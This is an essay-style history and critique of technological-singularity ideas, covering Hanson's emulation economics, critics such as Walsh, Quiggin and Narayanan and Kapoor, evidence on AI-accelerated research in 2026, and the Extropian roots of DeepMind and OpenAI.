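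In a made-up example, a million human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year each. An em lawyer costs $10,000 a year to run, including power, hardware and loan repayments, and clients buy four times as much legal work each time the price halves. The first em lawyers each bring in $90,000 a year more than they cost, so investors pay for more copies until the wage has fallen to $10,000. By then clients want a hundred times as much work, so there are 100 million lawyers, and their total pay has risen from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A human lawyer who needs $30,000 a year for food and housing can't live on the new wage.

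The increase in total pay depends on how clients respond. If they bought only twice as much work each time the price halved, total pay would stay at $100 billion. The wage would fall to $10,000 either way, and it would fall again if cheaper computers cut the running cost to $5,000. The only way to stop this is to limit copying. Hanson expected some families of copies to try, by agreeing on how many of themselves to make. That would work only until ems from another family borrowed enough money to learn the trade.

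Hanson expected ems to live on more than the bare minimum. Those who kept some leisure because it made them more productive would do better than those who kept none, and only spending that didn't pay for itself would disappear. He also thought human janitors would keep their jobs longer than human programmers, because early ems would have poor bodies.

### Fast minds and retired humans

An em can run at many different speeds, depending on the hardware. Hanson calculated that a robot body able to keep up with a mind running 260 times as fast as a human one would be about 7 millimetres tall, roughly 1/260 of a person's height. It would use 16 watts, enough to make it glow in air. Billions of such ems could live in a single high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling. They might prefer an artificial sun that rises and sets every five and a half minutes.

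*The Age of Em* (2016) moved most of this life into vast virtual cities, where emulated minds (ems) run at up to a thousand times human speed. Copies of the same person form clans. Fast ems rank above slow ones, and many ems return to the religious attitudes of farming societies. The economy might double every month.

Unmodified humans would retire and live on their investments. If a $1,000 investment kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, it would be worth about $4.1 million after a year. But people with no savings would have no investment income, and their wages would have collapsed. In 1994 Hanson advised readers to spread their money across shares and property, and to look for ways to sell part of their future wages in advance. For those who lost out anyway, he preferred taxing ems to banning them, though he noted that, measured per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit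 the relatively rich.

He also argued that politicians should not delay the first uploads. Computers would keep getting cheaper during a ban, so when it ended, the first few dozen people scanned could be copied more cheaply and run faster. Billions of their copies might fill almost every job before anyone else could compete.

All of this assumes that ems respect human property. Hanson compared the danger of a revolt to that of short people rising up tonight and killing everyone tall. Short people don't do this, he said, because they have tall friends and can't be sure who would be next. He concluded that ems should live and work among humans, and that treating them as property would be especially unwise. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when the two groups live at such different speeds. For an em running a thousand times as fast as a person, a one-minute conversation with a human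 takes almost seventeen hours.

### A short era

Hanson has given several dates for the start of the next growth mode. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) put it about a century and a half away. The growth paper gives 2067 or 2075 if industry goes through as many doublings as hunting or farming did, and 2120 if it goes through as many as brain growth did. But if he counted growth in total world output instead, using hunting and farming as guides, the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson considered his timing estimates less reliable than his estimates of speed.

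More recently he has said only that the change is likely in the next few centuries, according to a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. The transition would last about a decade. After it, the economy might double every few months or faster, and another transition might follow within a year or two.

The em era would therefore last less than a calendar year if it multiplied world output by a few hundred, as the hunting and farming eras each did. That takes eight or nine doublings, at one a month. But a year would seem like a thousand years to an em running a thousand times as fast as a human. Hanson expected the era to end when someone built competitive human-level AI or learned enough about the brain to redesign it substantially. He found what came after especially hard to predict. So although he rejects Vinge's opaque wall, his own forecast extends only a couple of calendar years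 further.

### If AI comes first

The "if" in the 1994 essay's title matters because employers may never need ems if engineers can build human-level AI before they can scan a brain. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) calls slow progress in other kinds of AI one of the book's most important assumptions. *The coming AI phase change* (2016) reports that Hanson had informally asked AI researchers about progress in their fields and concluded that human-level AI was still a couple of centuries away. Polls of experts at the time gave a median date in the 2040s. Scott Alexander complained that Hanson had set aside surveys with better methods in favour of his own.

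Hanson replied in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, on Overcoming Bias, that new technologies rarely replace old ones everywhere when both the old and the new are varied and people use them for many purposes. Machines have been taking over physical work for centuries, but no single machine took over all of it at once, and people still do many tasks by hand. Mental work is at least as varied. Computers have an advantage over people because their hardware keeps improving and the brain's doesn't. Ems would run on the same hardware as other software, so they could win back many of the jobs that humans had lost. He thought the main threat to this scenario was a single team discovering how to build a general AI, an idea he called "pretty crazy".

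In the book, Hanson put the chance that his analysis would be a useful guide at 30 per cent or more if his key assumptions held, and 5 per cent or more overall. In the later post he raised the overall figure to 80 per cent. He offered new arguments about software but no new evidence that anyone could scan a brain. The bet he proposed also starts only once ems are as cheap as the median human worker, so it does not test whether they will ever be that cheap.

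A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that precisely simulated brains would arrive late and face tough competition from intelligent machines. Hanson's theory of wages supports this objection, because it says pay falls to the running cost of the cheapest worker who can do the job, and an em may not be the cheapest. By Kurzweil's estimates, uploading a particular person could take a thousand times as much computing power as matching what a brain does. In the example above, an AI lawyer that costs $1,000 a year would put the $10,000 ems out of work.

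The order of events that Hanson assumed in 1994 also looks less likely now. Companies have built language models that do a wide range of mental work, but nobody has emulated a human brain. Just imaging one at 10-nanometre resolution would produce about 10<sup>21</sup> bytes, or a billion terabytes, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Hanson may still be right that ems could keep some jobs for a long time, but they would join an economy that AI had already changed.

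### What ems would want

Much of Hanson's analysis depends on ems behaving like people. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2016) that the book tacitly treats ems as "just as human as you or me". Caplan wrote that if Hanson were agnostic about this, about half the book would cover the lives of biological humans, but the actual share is more like 2 per cent.

Hanson answers that ems inherit their desires from the people whose brains engineers scan, and that the first engineers won't know enough about the brain to change much. That is a good reason to expect ordinary human motives in the first em, but a weaker one for the millionth copy, because Hanson also expected competition to select for unusual values. Lenders would look for capable people willing to work for very little. They would also favour ems who didn't mind making a copy that would probably fail and lose its computer.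 Many people would regard that as death, but Hanson thought others might compare it to getting drunk at a party and forgetting the evening, and he expected selection to favour people who saw it that way. Within a few calendar years, the typical em could still be human but have values as unusual as those of a member of an extreme religious order.

Nick Bostrom extended this idea in his 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution". He imagined uploads replacing parts of their minds with cheaper, specialised modules. If a mind assembled from such modules could do the work without being conscious, competition would favour it, and the world might become very rich with nobody left to enjoy it. In another scenario, the minds stay conscious but give up play, humour, art and friendship because these no longer help them compete. Bostrom thought avoiding such outcomes would require a singleton powerful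 enough to control evolution.

Hanson's scenario rules out the first of these outcomes during the em era, because nobody then understands the brain well enough to take it apart. But he expects that era to last only a year or two.

Hanson has a better reply to the second objection. Selection would favour ems who value life even when it is short and hard, so those who survived would mostly be glad to exist. This partly answers the objection, because people have often found their lives worth living in conditions that would horrify a modern reader. But it shows only that the ems would accept their lives. A lender cares whether an em will keep working and repay the loan, and an em might do both while miserable.

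In the 1994 essay, Hanson also raised a worse possibility, that thieves could steal one copy of an em, make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. He thought someone might even use torture to change ems' values, if that worked, but suspected that human values were varied enough to make this unnecessary.

Hanson is also less troubled than Bostrom by the prospect that values will change. In May 2000 he told the Extropians list that he especially liked a passage in which Moravec wrote that "survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing". Bostrom thinks survival could be pointless if we lose what we care about. Hanson and Bostrom could therefore agree on every economic forecast in this scenario and still disagree about whether to prevent it.

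### Hanson's view in 2026

Hanson still expects a faster growth mode, but he no longer ties it so closely to ems. In the passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he says the most likely cause is an economy dominated by AI, perhaps as emulations or perhaps in "more alien forms". The growth forecast then depends less on brain scanning, but it no longer supports much of the detail in the book. Clans and subsistence wages for people who remember being human follow from copying human minds, and an economy of other kinds of AI might have neither.

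Hanson also still objects to treating artificial minds as outsiders. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, he extended his warning about segregating uploads to cover any AI capable of wanting to revolt. In September 2026 he published a post called "Don't Other AIs".

Most of his writing that autumn was about cultural drift, his term for societies changing their values without enough feedback to eliminate harmful changes. He warned that unless people find a better way to adapt than mass death and fragmentation, civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely. In 1994 he had expected copying to make selection a powerful force again, but now he worries that there is too little selection. A collapse would also violate his growth forecast's assumption that the industrial economy keeps doubling until the next mode begins.

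## The case against a singularity

Critics of these scenarios reject different parts of them. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) concluded that every careful account of the singularity combines three claims: progress accelerates, some minds become superintelligent, and history then breaks with what came before. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to think this step matters more than earlier ones in the evolution of complex systems. Modis argues that progress follows a logistic curve, so the acceleration will not last. Other critics think that superhuman machines will take much longer than Kurzweil expects, that they will improve themselves only slowly, or that the economy will take decades to absorb them.

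### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked for him, published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They thought a singularity might happen one day, but not by 2045. As AI Impacts summarizes their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or build something equivalent from scratch.

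Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain would take far too long because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and must keep extending their theories. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrasted the brain with a computer, which has billions of identical transistors. Evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job, so understanding one may reveal little about the next. They doubted that copying the brain would avoid the problem, since the brain simulations of the day covered only a small part of what neurons do. Programs built from scratch gave nonsensical answers outside their narrow fields.

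Kurzweil answered in the same magazine later that month. He again argued that the genome is too small to specify trillions of structures individually, so most of the brain's apparent complexity must come from repeated patterns and learning.

He also denied that software improves slowly. A standard production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, which is 43 million times as fast. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

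The genome argument is a good answer to the claim that every structure is unique. The planning example is less helpful because programmers already had a working method for that problem and made it faster, whereas nobody in 2011 had a working program for general intelligence.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning allows people to simulate systems they do not understand. Hanson had relied on the same idea for his ems. But scanning only helps if engineers know which details of a neuron they can leave out, and learning this takes some of the understanding that Allen and Greaves thought would come slowly.

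### Walsh on limits and diminishing returns

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected machines to surpass people within thirty or forty years. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh 2016), he argued only against runaway growth, in which a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence then increases exponentially. He pointed out that whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale, because exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Intelligence has no agreed unit.

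Two of Walsh's six arguments are about limits to intelligence. Physics limits any machine, and complex systems often have limits of their own. For example, primates with larger brains live in larger groups, and this correlation suggests that a person can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit, and Walsh saw little reason to assume that it is far above the human level.

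The other limit comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires as it gets larger. If a computer can check every possible route through at most 20 cities, a computer a million times as fast could manage only 24 in the same time. Some problems have no general method for solving them, however fast the computer. Walsh admitted that AI mostly uses shortcuts that find good answers without checking everything, but he thought these shortcuts have limits too.

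The usual reply is that people face the same limits. A machine can plan deliveries better than any human without finding the perfect route, and a ceiling on intelligence matters only if it is close to the human level. Human brains had to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, so it would be surprising if they were near the maximum. The limits are real, but they are little evidence about whether machines can far surpass us.

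Walsh's argument from diminishing returns is stronger because it applies at any level of intelligence. He noted that AI systems often improve quickly at first and then stall. If each gain is half the one before, the total improvement stays below a fixed limit, however many times the system redesigns itself. Citing the "complexity brake," Walsh added that the problems may also get harder as the machines improve.

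The technologist Ramez Naam has quantified this objection by supposing that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. In a passage quoted by Gwern, an essayist who doubts that complexity is a serious barrier to AI, Naam calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. His calculation assumes that the team could design only a mind equal to itself, but the team had already designed one twice as intelligent. With this corrected, the next AI would be about 2.8 times as intelligent as the team, and those after it 3.4 and 3.7 times, approaching a limit of 4. So Naam is right that gains would dwindle on his assumption, but wrong that successors would be less intelligent than their designers. If difficulty rose in direct proportion to intelligence, every generation would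 be twice as intelligent as the last.

Another argument, which Walsh considered one of the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not helped anyone improve neural networks. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to learn how to learn. Yudkowsky answers that people cannot edit their brains, whereas an AI could work on its own code.

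The remaining two arguments are weaker. Walsh used Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog to argue that speed is not intelligence, which Vinge had never denied. He also objected to treating the human level as a tipping point, since nothing in nature makes it special. But the human level matters here because people currently do the research, and a machine that matches them at it can add millions of researchers. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied to all six arguments in "The Singularity May Be Near" and reached similar conclusions, except that he thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

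### Cheap computing and slow sectors

In October 2005, the Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* and asked what would happen to the economy if Kurzweil was right about computers. In *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), he wrote that computing and communications had improved enormously, but that technological change had become very slow elsewhere. His copy of the book had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. The average American spent more time driving to work and the shops than a generation earlier.

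Quiggin expected computing power to grow about a thousandfold in twenty years. The effect on living standards would depend on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more of it people buy when the price falls. If the price drops to a thousandth, spending on computing changes as follows:

- With an elasticity of 0.5, people buy about 32 times as much, so spending falls to about a thirtieth.
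- With an elasticity of 1, they buy a thousand times as much and spend the same as before.
- With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy about 32,000 times as much, so spending rises about thirtyfold.

In the first case, computing becomes almost free and stops contributing much to growth. People still pay for housing, transport and care, which improve at their old pace. In the last case, computing takes over more and more of the economy, which starts to grow at roughly the pace of Moore's law. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because the economy keeps growing at its familiar rate of about 3 per cent only if the elasticity stays very close to one.

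He thought it might stay there because of problems like weather forecasting, where each equal improvement takes several times as much computing as the last. He judged the elasticity to be slightly above one and was unconvinced that the singularity was near. But he did not rule out very fast growth, and he thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

Tyler Emerson, who then ran the Singularity Institute, replied in the comments that computing had grown exponentially for a century and was nowhere near its physical limits. This defends Kurzweil's trend but does not address Quiggin's point, which assumes the trend continues. Another reader objected that contracts between publishers, not technology, had delayed the book. That supports Quiggin's point, because faster computers do not speed up contract negotiations either.

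A better reply is that AI changes what people can buy with computing. In 2005 a cheaper computer could not drive a taxi or look after a patient. If machines learn to do the work of the slow sectors, those sectors are no longer slow, and demand for computing should rise sharply. Quiggin's argument therefore depends on how much human work machines remain unable to do.

He republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026), with a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, as something always twenty years away. He posted it again in November as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin 2026), this time applying the same question to AI companies, whose product was getting much cheaper while demand grew fast. If superintelligent agents arrived, AI would take over the economy. Otherwise, it might transform fields such as coding and mathematics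 but have little effect on most others, in which case investors would lose most of what they had spent on data centres. He wrote that "no one can tell for sure" but found the second outcome slightly more plausible.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion by studying how earlier technologies spread. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they reject fast takeoff. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

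They mainly argue that a more capable model changes nothing until people use it. At a World Bank conference, Narayanan divided the process into stages, each with its own obstacles.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Building products | AI code editors | Studies of how much they help | The gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably |
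| Early adoption | People making simple apps | Surveys | Learning to use the product, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extremely personalised software | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Reliability is an obstacle because even small error rates compound over long tasks. If an AI agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes a hundred-step task only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes the task about 90 per cent of the time. Developers often discover the remaining failures only after release. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of driverless Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot and honked at one another in the middle of the night.

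AI companies are an awkward case for this theory because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025) argues that the normal-technology thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the system and people can maintain them. This mostly clarifies the thesis, but it also makes it compatible with an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory. The thesis then becomes a claim about how well the rest of the world can restrain such a system, which Yudkowsky also disputes.

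The blogger theahura thinks the disagreement depends on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can do. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura 2026) proposes paying people to record themselves doing a task, then training the next model on the recordings. An AI that could also manage other AIs might remove many of the delays caused by human organisations. The economist Noah Smith makes a different objection in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Businesses tend to adopt a technology quickly once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, so adoption that is slow on average includes many sudden local changes. A long wait followed by rapid adoption would give institutions less time to adapt than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

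### What AI has overtaken

Allen and Greaves were wrong about the route to general-purpose AI, since large language models needed neither a detailed theory of the brain nor a copy of it. The complexity brake no longer limits AI in the way they supposed, though it may still slow neuroscience. Their complaint that programs cannot work outside a narrow field is also outdated. Patel, in a passage quoted by Noahpinion, recalls that a leading model in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026 he credited an AI with solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. The official verdict will take longer because the prize rules require two years of scrutiny after publication.

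Walsh's observation that better AI does not help anyone to improve AI no longer holds either. Between August and October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

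Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. But even the lower estimates contradict Walsh's picture of 2016, in which every improvement to the algorithms came from human effort alone.

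The same study weakens Naam's September 2026 claim that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz grants that one could defend this view by looking only at released models. The acceleration becomes clear only with the models Anthropic was still using internally.

### What still stands

AI research still faces diminishing returns. Noahpinion describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each further unit of progress requires more research spending. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

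METR's interviews and informal polls support the same conclusion. Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Part of the gap may come from employees overestimating their productivity, and the best model was available for only a small part of the year. But research also requires computing power and good ideas, which faster programming does not automatically provide.

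AI also still seems to struggle with research that has no clear right answer, which Good's loop would require. In an August 2026 essay listed in their *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. They base this on only two case studies, which they call early evidence. METR's findings do not settle the matter either because, as Lorica points out, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

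Adoption outside the technology industry has been slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global survey by the consultancy PwC in which 14 per cent of workers used generative AI daily and 6 per cent used agents. These shares may already have risen, because agents have improved quickly. The historian Lee Vinsel told a conference in November 2026 that people were adopting the technology in "the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel 2026).

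The psychologist Gary Marcus argues in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (Marcus 2026), a reply to the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and to Elon Musk, that none of the usual definitions of a singularity has been met. People can still switch the machines off, they have not merged with them, and no machine far surpasses every human at everything. Some employers that cut staff because of AI are hiring again. Marcus is right about the definitions, but this does not help predict whether one will soon be met.

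### What nobody has tested

No current result can show where Walsh's ceiling on intelligence lies. Machines have passed people in particular fields, but a ceiling well above the human level would have no visible effect until machines came close to it. Benchmark scores cannot rise above 100 per cent however capable the machine is, so a score that stops there is not evidence of a ceiling on intelligence.

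No one has shown whether ideas will get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop AI research at Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. Mowshowitz argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam's square law would also allow large early gains before progress levelled off, so a doubling of speed in one year is consistent with either view. The next few doublings would be more informative, especially if computing power and research budgets did not also grow.

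The economic forecasts will take longer to test. In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expects the transformation to take "decades, not months or years", and he and Kapoor published their essay less than two years ago. Quiggin's elasticity is easier to track, because companies report both their AI prices and how much customers spend. If prices keep falling and total spending falls too, he will have good evidence that the slow sectors are limiting the effect of cheap computing.

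## How the idea reached the AI companies

Moravec, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagree about nearly everything that would follow human-level AI, but in the 1990s they all belonged to or wrote for the same small circle, the Extropians. The name comes from "extropy", the founders' term for the opposite of entropy (disorder). Max More, a British philosopher living in California, and his fellow student Tom Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and the group's mailing list opened in 1991.

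Extropians hoped to live indefinitely, settle space and redesign their own bodies and minds. Many were libertarians, and More's statement of their principles included "spontaneous order", the idea that markets and other unplanned systems usually organise themselves better than a planner could organise them. Some Extropians had paid to have their bodies frozen after death, in case later doctors could revive them.

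*Extropy* published Hanson's 1994 essay on uploads, and Moravec spoke at the group's first conference that year. Yudkowsky announced his halving argument on the list in 1996. Bostrom, then a student in London, was a member, as were Sandberg and Hal Finney, a programmer who later received the first bitcoin payment. Vinge joined them for the 1998 debate on whether anyone can describe a world of minds greater than our own.

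The Extropy Institute, which More ran, closed in 2006 after its board decided its work was essentially done. By then former list members had started new institutions. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Sandberg joined him. The institute supported Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky later held their debate.

These writers had spent years reading one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently. For example, they all assumed that a mind is a process that could run on a computer.

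### An institute, a conference and a university

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who had made their money in the internet business. The institute first aimed to build a superintelligence quickly, but as Yudkowsky's own goal changed, its aim became making one safe. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became one of its most important donors.

In 2006 Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Thiel started the Singularity Summit at Stanford. The institute held it every year until 2012, in the San Francisco area or New York. Kurzweil spoke at all seven meetings, and Vinge spoke in 2008 and 2012. The organisers invited doubters, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben in 2006, and Gary Marcus in 2009. The summits brought academics and investors into a discussion that had mostly taken place on mailing lists.

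Kurzweil also founded Singularity University in 2008 with Peter Diamandis, the creator of the X Prize competitions. It taught executives and entrepreneurs about technologies that Kurzweil expected to improve exponentially, and how to use them, but gave no degrees. It rented space at a NASA research centre in California, and Google was an early sponsor.

By 2012 two organizations with different aims were using the word "singularity". Yudkowsky's institute wanted to prevent a disaster, while Singularity University mostly taught people to prepare for an opportunity. That December the institute sold the summit and the rights to its name to the university, and a month later the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering at about the same time.

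### How DeepMind found its first investor

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand who co-founded DeepMind, told Patel in October 2023 that he formed his forecast of human-level AI around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took from the book the claims that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. These trends would make any learning algorithm that improves with more computing and data increasingly valuable, so people would have a growing incentive to find such algorithms.

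Legg used Kurzweil's trends but did not rely on his plan to copy the brain's design from scans. This made his version a better guide to large language models, whose algorithms were not copied from brain scans.

In a blog post at the end of 2011, Legg gave human-level AI a most likely date of 2025 and a mean date of 2028. He used a log-normal distribution, which allows for long delays. If the distribution starts in 2011, it implies a 50 per cent chance by about 2027. His estimate in 2023 was nearly the same, a 50 per cent chance by 2028.

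Legg also took the danger seriously. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch had already awarded him a $10,000 prize for his work on machine superintelligence.

Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, and Mustafa Suleyman. Few investors would consider a company whose goal was human-level AI. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at that year's Singularity Summit, partly to reach Thiel, who held a party for the speakers at his house. Hassabis has recalled that he decided not to pitch the company there. He knew that Thiel played chess, so he talked about why the game works so well and suggested it was because of the tension between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited them back the next day, and his venture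 firm became DeepMind's first large investor.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded, had interested many people in human-level AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman witnessed OpenAI's founding but not DeepMind's. If he is right, Yudkowsky did a great deal to start the race he feared, though he had wanted to settle AI's goals before anyone built it.

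OpenAI grew out of fear of Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Vinge had made the same argument, that a ban only lets someone else win, and Altman used it as a reason to found a company. Musk and Thiel were among the backers when OpenAI started that December. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spoken at two summits, invested early in DeepMind and led the first large funding round for Anthropic in 2021.

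### Joy, Lanier and the comparison with religion

Kurzweil's 1999 book also prompted the best-known early attack on these ideas. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and read part of the manuscript. He found the forecast believable and was horrified by it. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in that their products might copy themselves, and a small group could make them without rare materials or large factories.

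Joy proposed relinquishment, or giving up research that was too dangerous. He pointed out that the United States had already given up biological weapons. Kurzweil replied that a broad ban would need a totalitarian state to enforce it and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. He accepted narrower limits, such as a ban on nanobots able to copy themselves in the wild.

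The history of biological weapons partly supports both men. States signed a treaty against them, which shows that governments can give up a useful technology, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme after signing. Training a frontier AI now takes large data centres, which are much easier to find than a biological laboratory. That makes Joy's proposal more practical for AI than it seemed in 2000, at least while training requires such large data centres.

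Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had helped popularise virtual reality, disagreed with Joy about the threat. In "One Half of a Manifesto", which the website Edge published later that year, he attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism", the belief that people are best understood as information-processing systems. He thought software was too fragile to produce superhuman machines, because programmers had not improved it much even as computers became much faster.

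Kurzweil's counterexample to Lanier's argument was speech recognition. In 1985 a program that recognized 1,000 words cost $5,000, and by 2000 one that recognized 100,000 words cost $50. Large language models have since weakened that argument much more. But better programs do not refute Lanier's warning that people can make a machine seem intelligent by lowering their own standards, for instance by changing how they work to suit a bad program.

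Other critics compared the movement to a religion. The novelist Ken MacLeod had a character mock the singularity as a rapture for nerds, a reference to the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven before the end of the world. Believers in both expect history to end soon and at least some people to live forever. The likeness is easiest to see in "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment from 2010 in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it was possible but did not help create it. Fisher and Severini note that scholars have likened it to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet.

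A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true, so the comparison cannot refute Moravec's figures or Yudkowsky's premises. It is a better criticism of Kurzweil's claim that the singularity is humanity's destiny.

### Why researchers stopped using the word

By the 2010s "singularity" had too many meanings to be useful. In 2007 Yudkowsky had counted three schools, which used it to mean accelerating change, an unpredictable future or an intelligence explosion. Sandberg later counted nine overlapping versions. Bostrom avoided the word in *Superintelligence*, writing that it had picked up an "almost millenarian" aura. Researchers who wanted a respectable name for their goal increasingly used "artificial general intelligence", which Legg had suggested to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title in the early 2000s.

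Fisher and Severini argue that the assumptions stayed the same when the vocabulary changed. They distinguish strong believers, who think AI will inevitably transform the world, from weak ones, who think this is only likely. Bostrom belongs to the second group. He rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about timing and relied on surveys of experts, most of whom expected human-level AI by the middle of the century. But only 31 per cent of those approached for the main survey replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey's organisers. Fisher and Severini suspect that many respondents had taken their dates from the writers Bostrom was trying not to rely on.

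This is plausible, given how small the field was, but nobody asked the respondents where their forecasts came from. Later surveys reached thousands of researchers outside these circles, and many of them also expected human-level AI this century.

The case is stronger for two heads of AI companies. Altman's 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" presented exponential progress as unstoppable. Suleyman distanced himself from the movement in *The Coming Wave* (2023), but still described technology as growing exponentially and almost beyond control. According to Fisher and Severini, he avoided giving the universe a purpose only by giving technology its own fate. They add that such beliefs encourage competition, because anyone who thinks the technology is inevitable and decisive has a reason to build it first. Altman's email to Musk closely fits this description.

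Fisher and Severini also found a forerunner whom most histories leave out. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal production. He later extended it to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams could not have known about computers, so his date is close to recent claims only by coincidence, which is a reason not to give any forecaster much credit for a date that happens to come close.

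### The charge of eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres harshly criticised the movement in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share members and ideas, and descend from early twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society.

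Gebru and Torres think that the same wish to create superior beings now drives the effort to build human-level AI, and that the harm falls on people who are already badly off. They also argue that a system meant to do everything has no defined purpose to test it against, so nobody can show that it is safe. They would prefer companies to build systems for specific tasks.

The Extropians list provides some evidence for the first charge. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a message he sent to the list in 1996, in which he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He said he repudiated the message and did not support eugenics in the common sense of the term.

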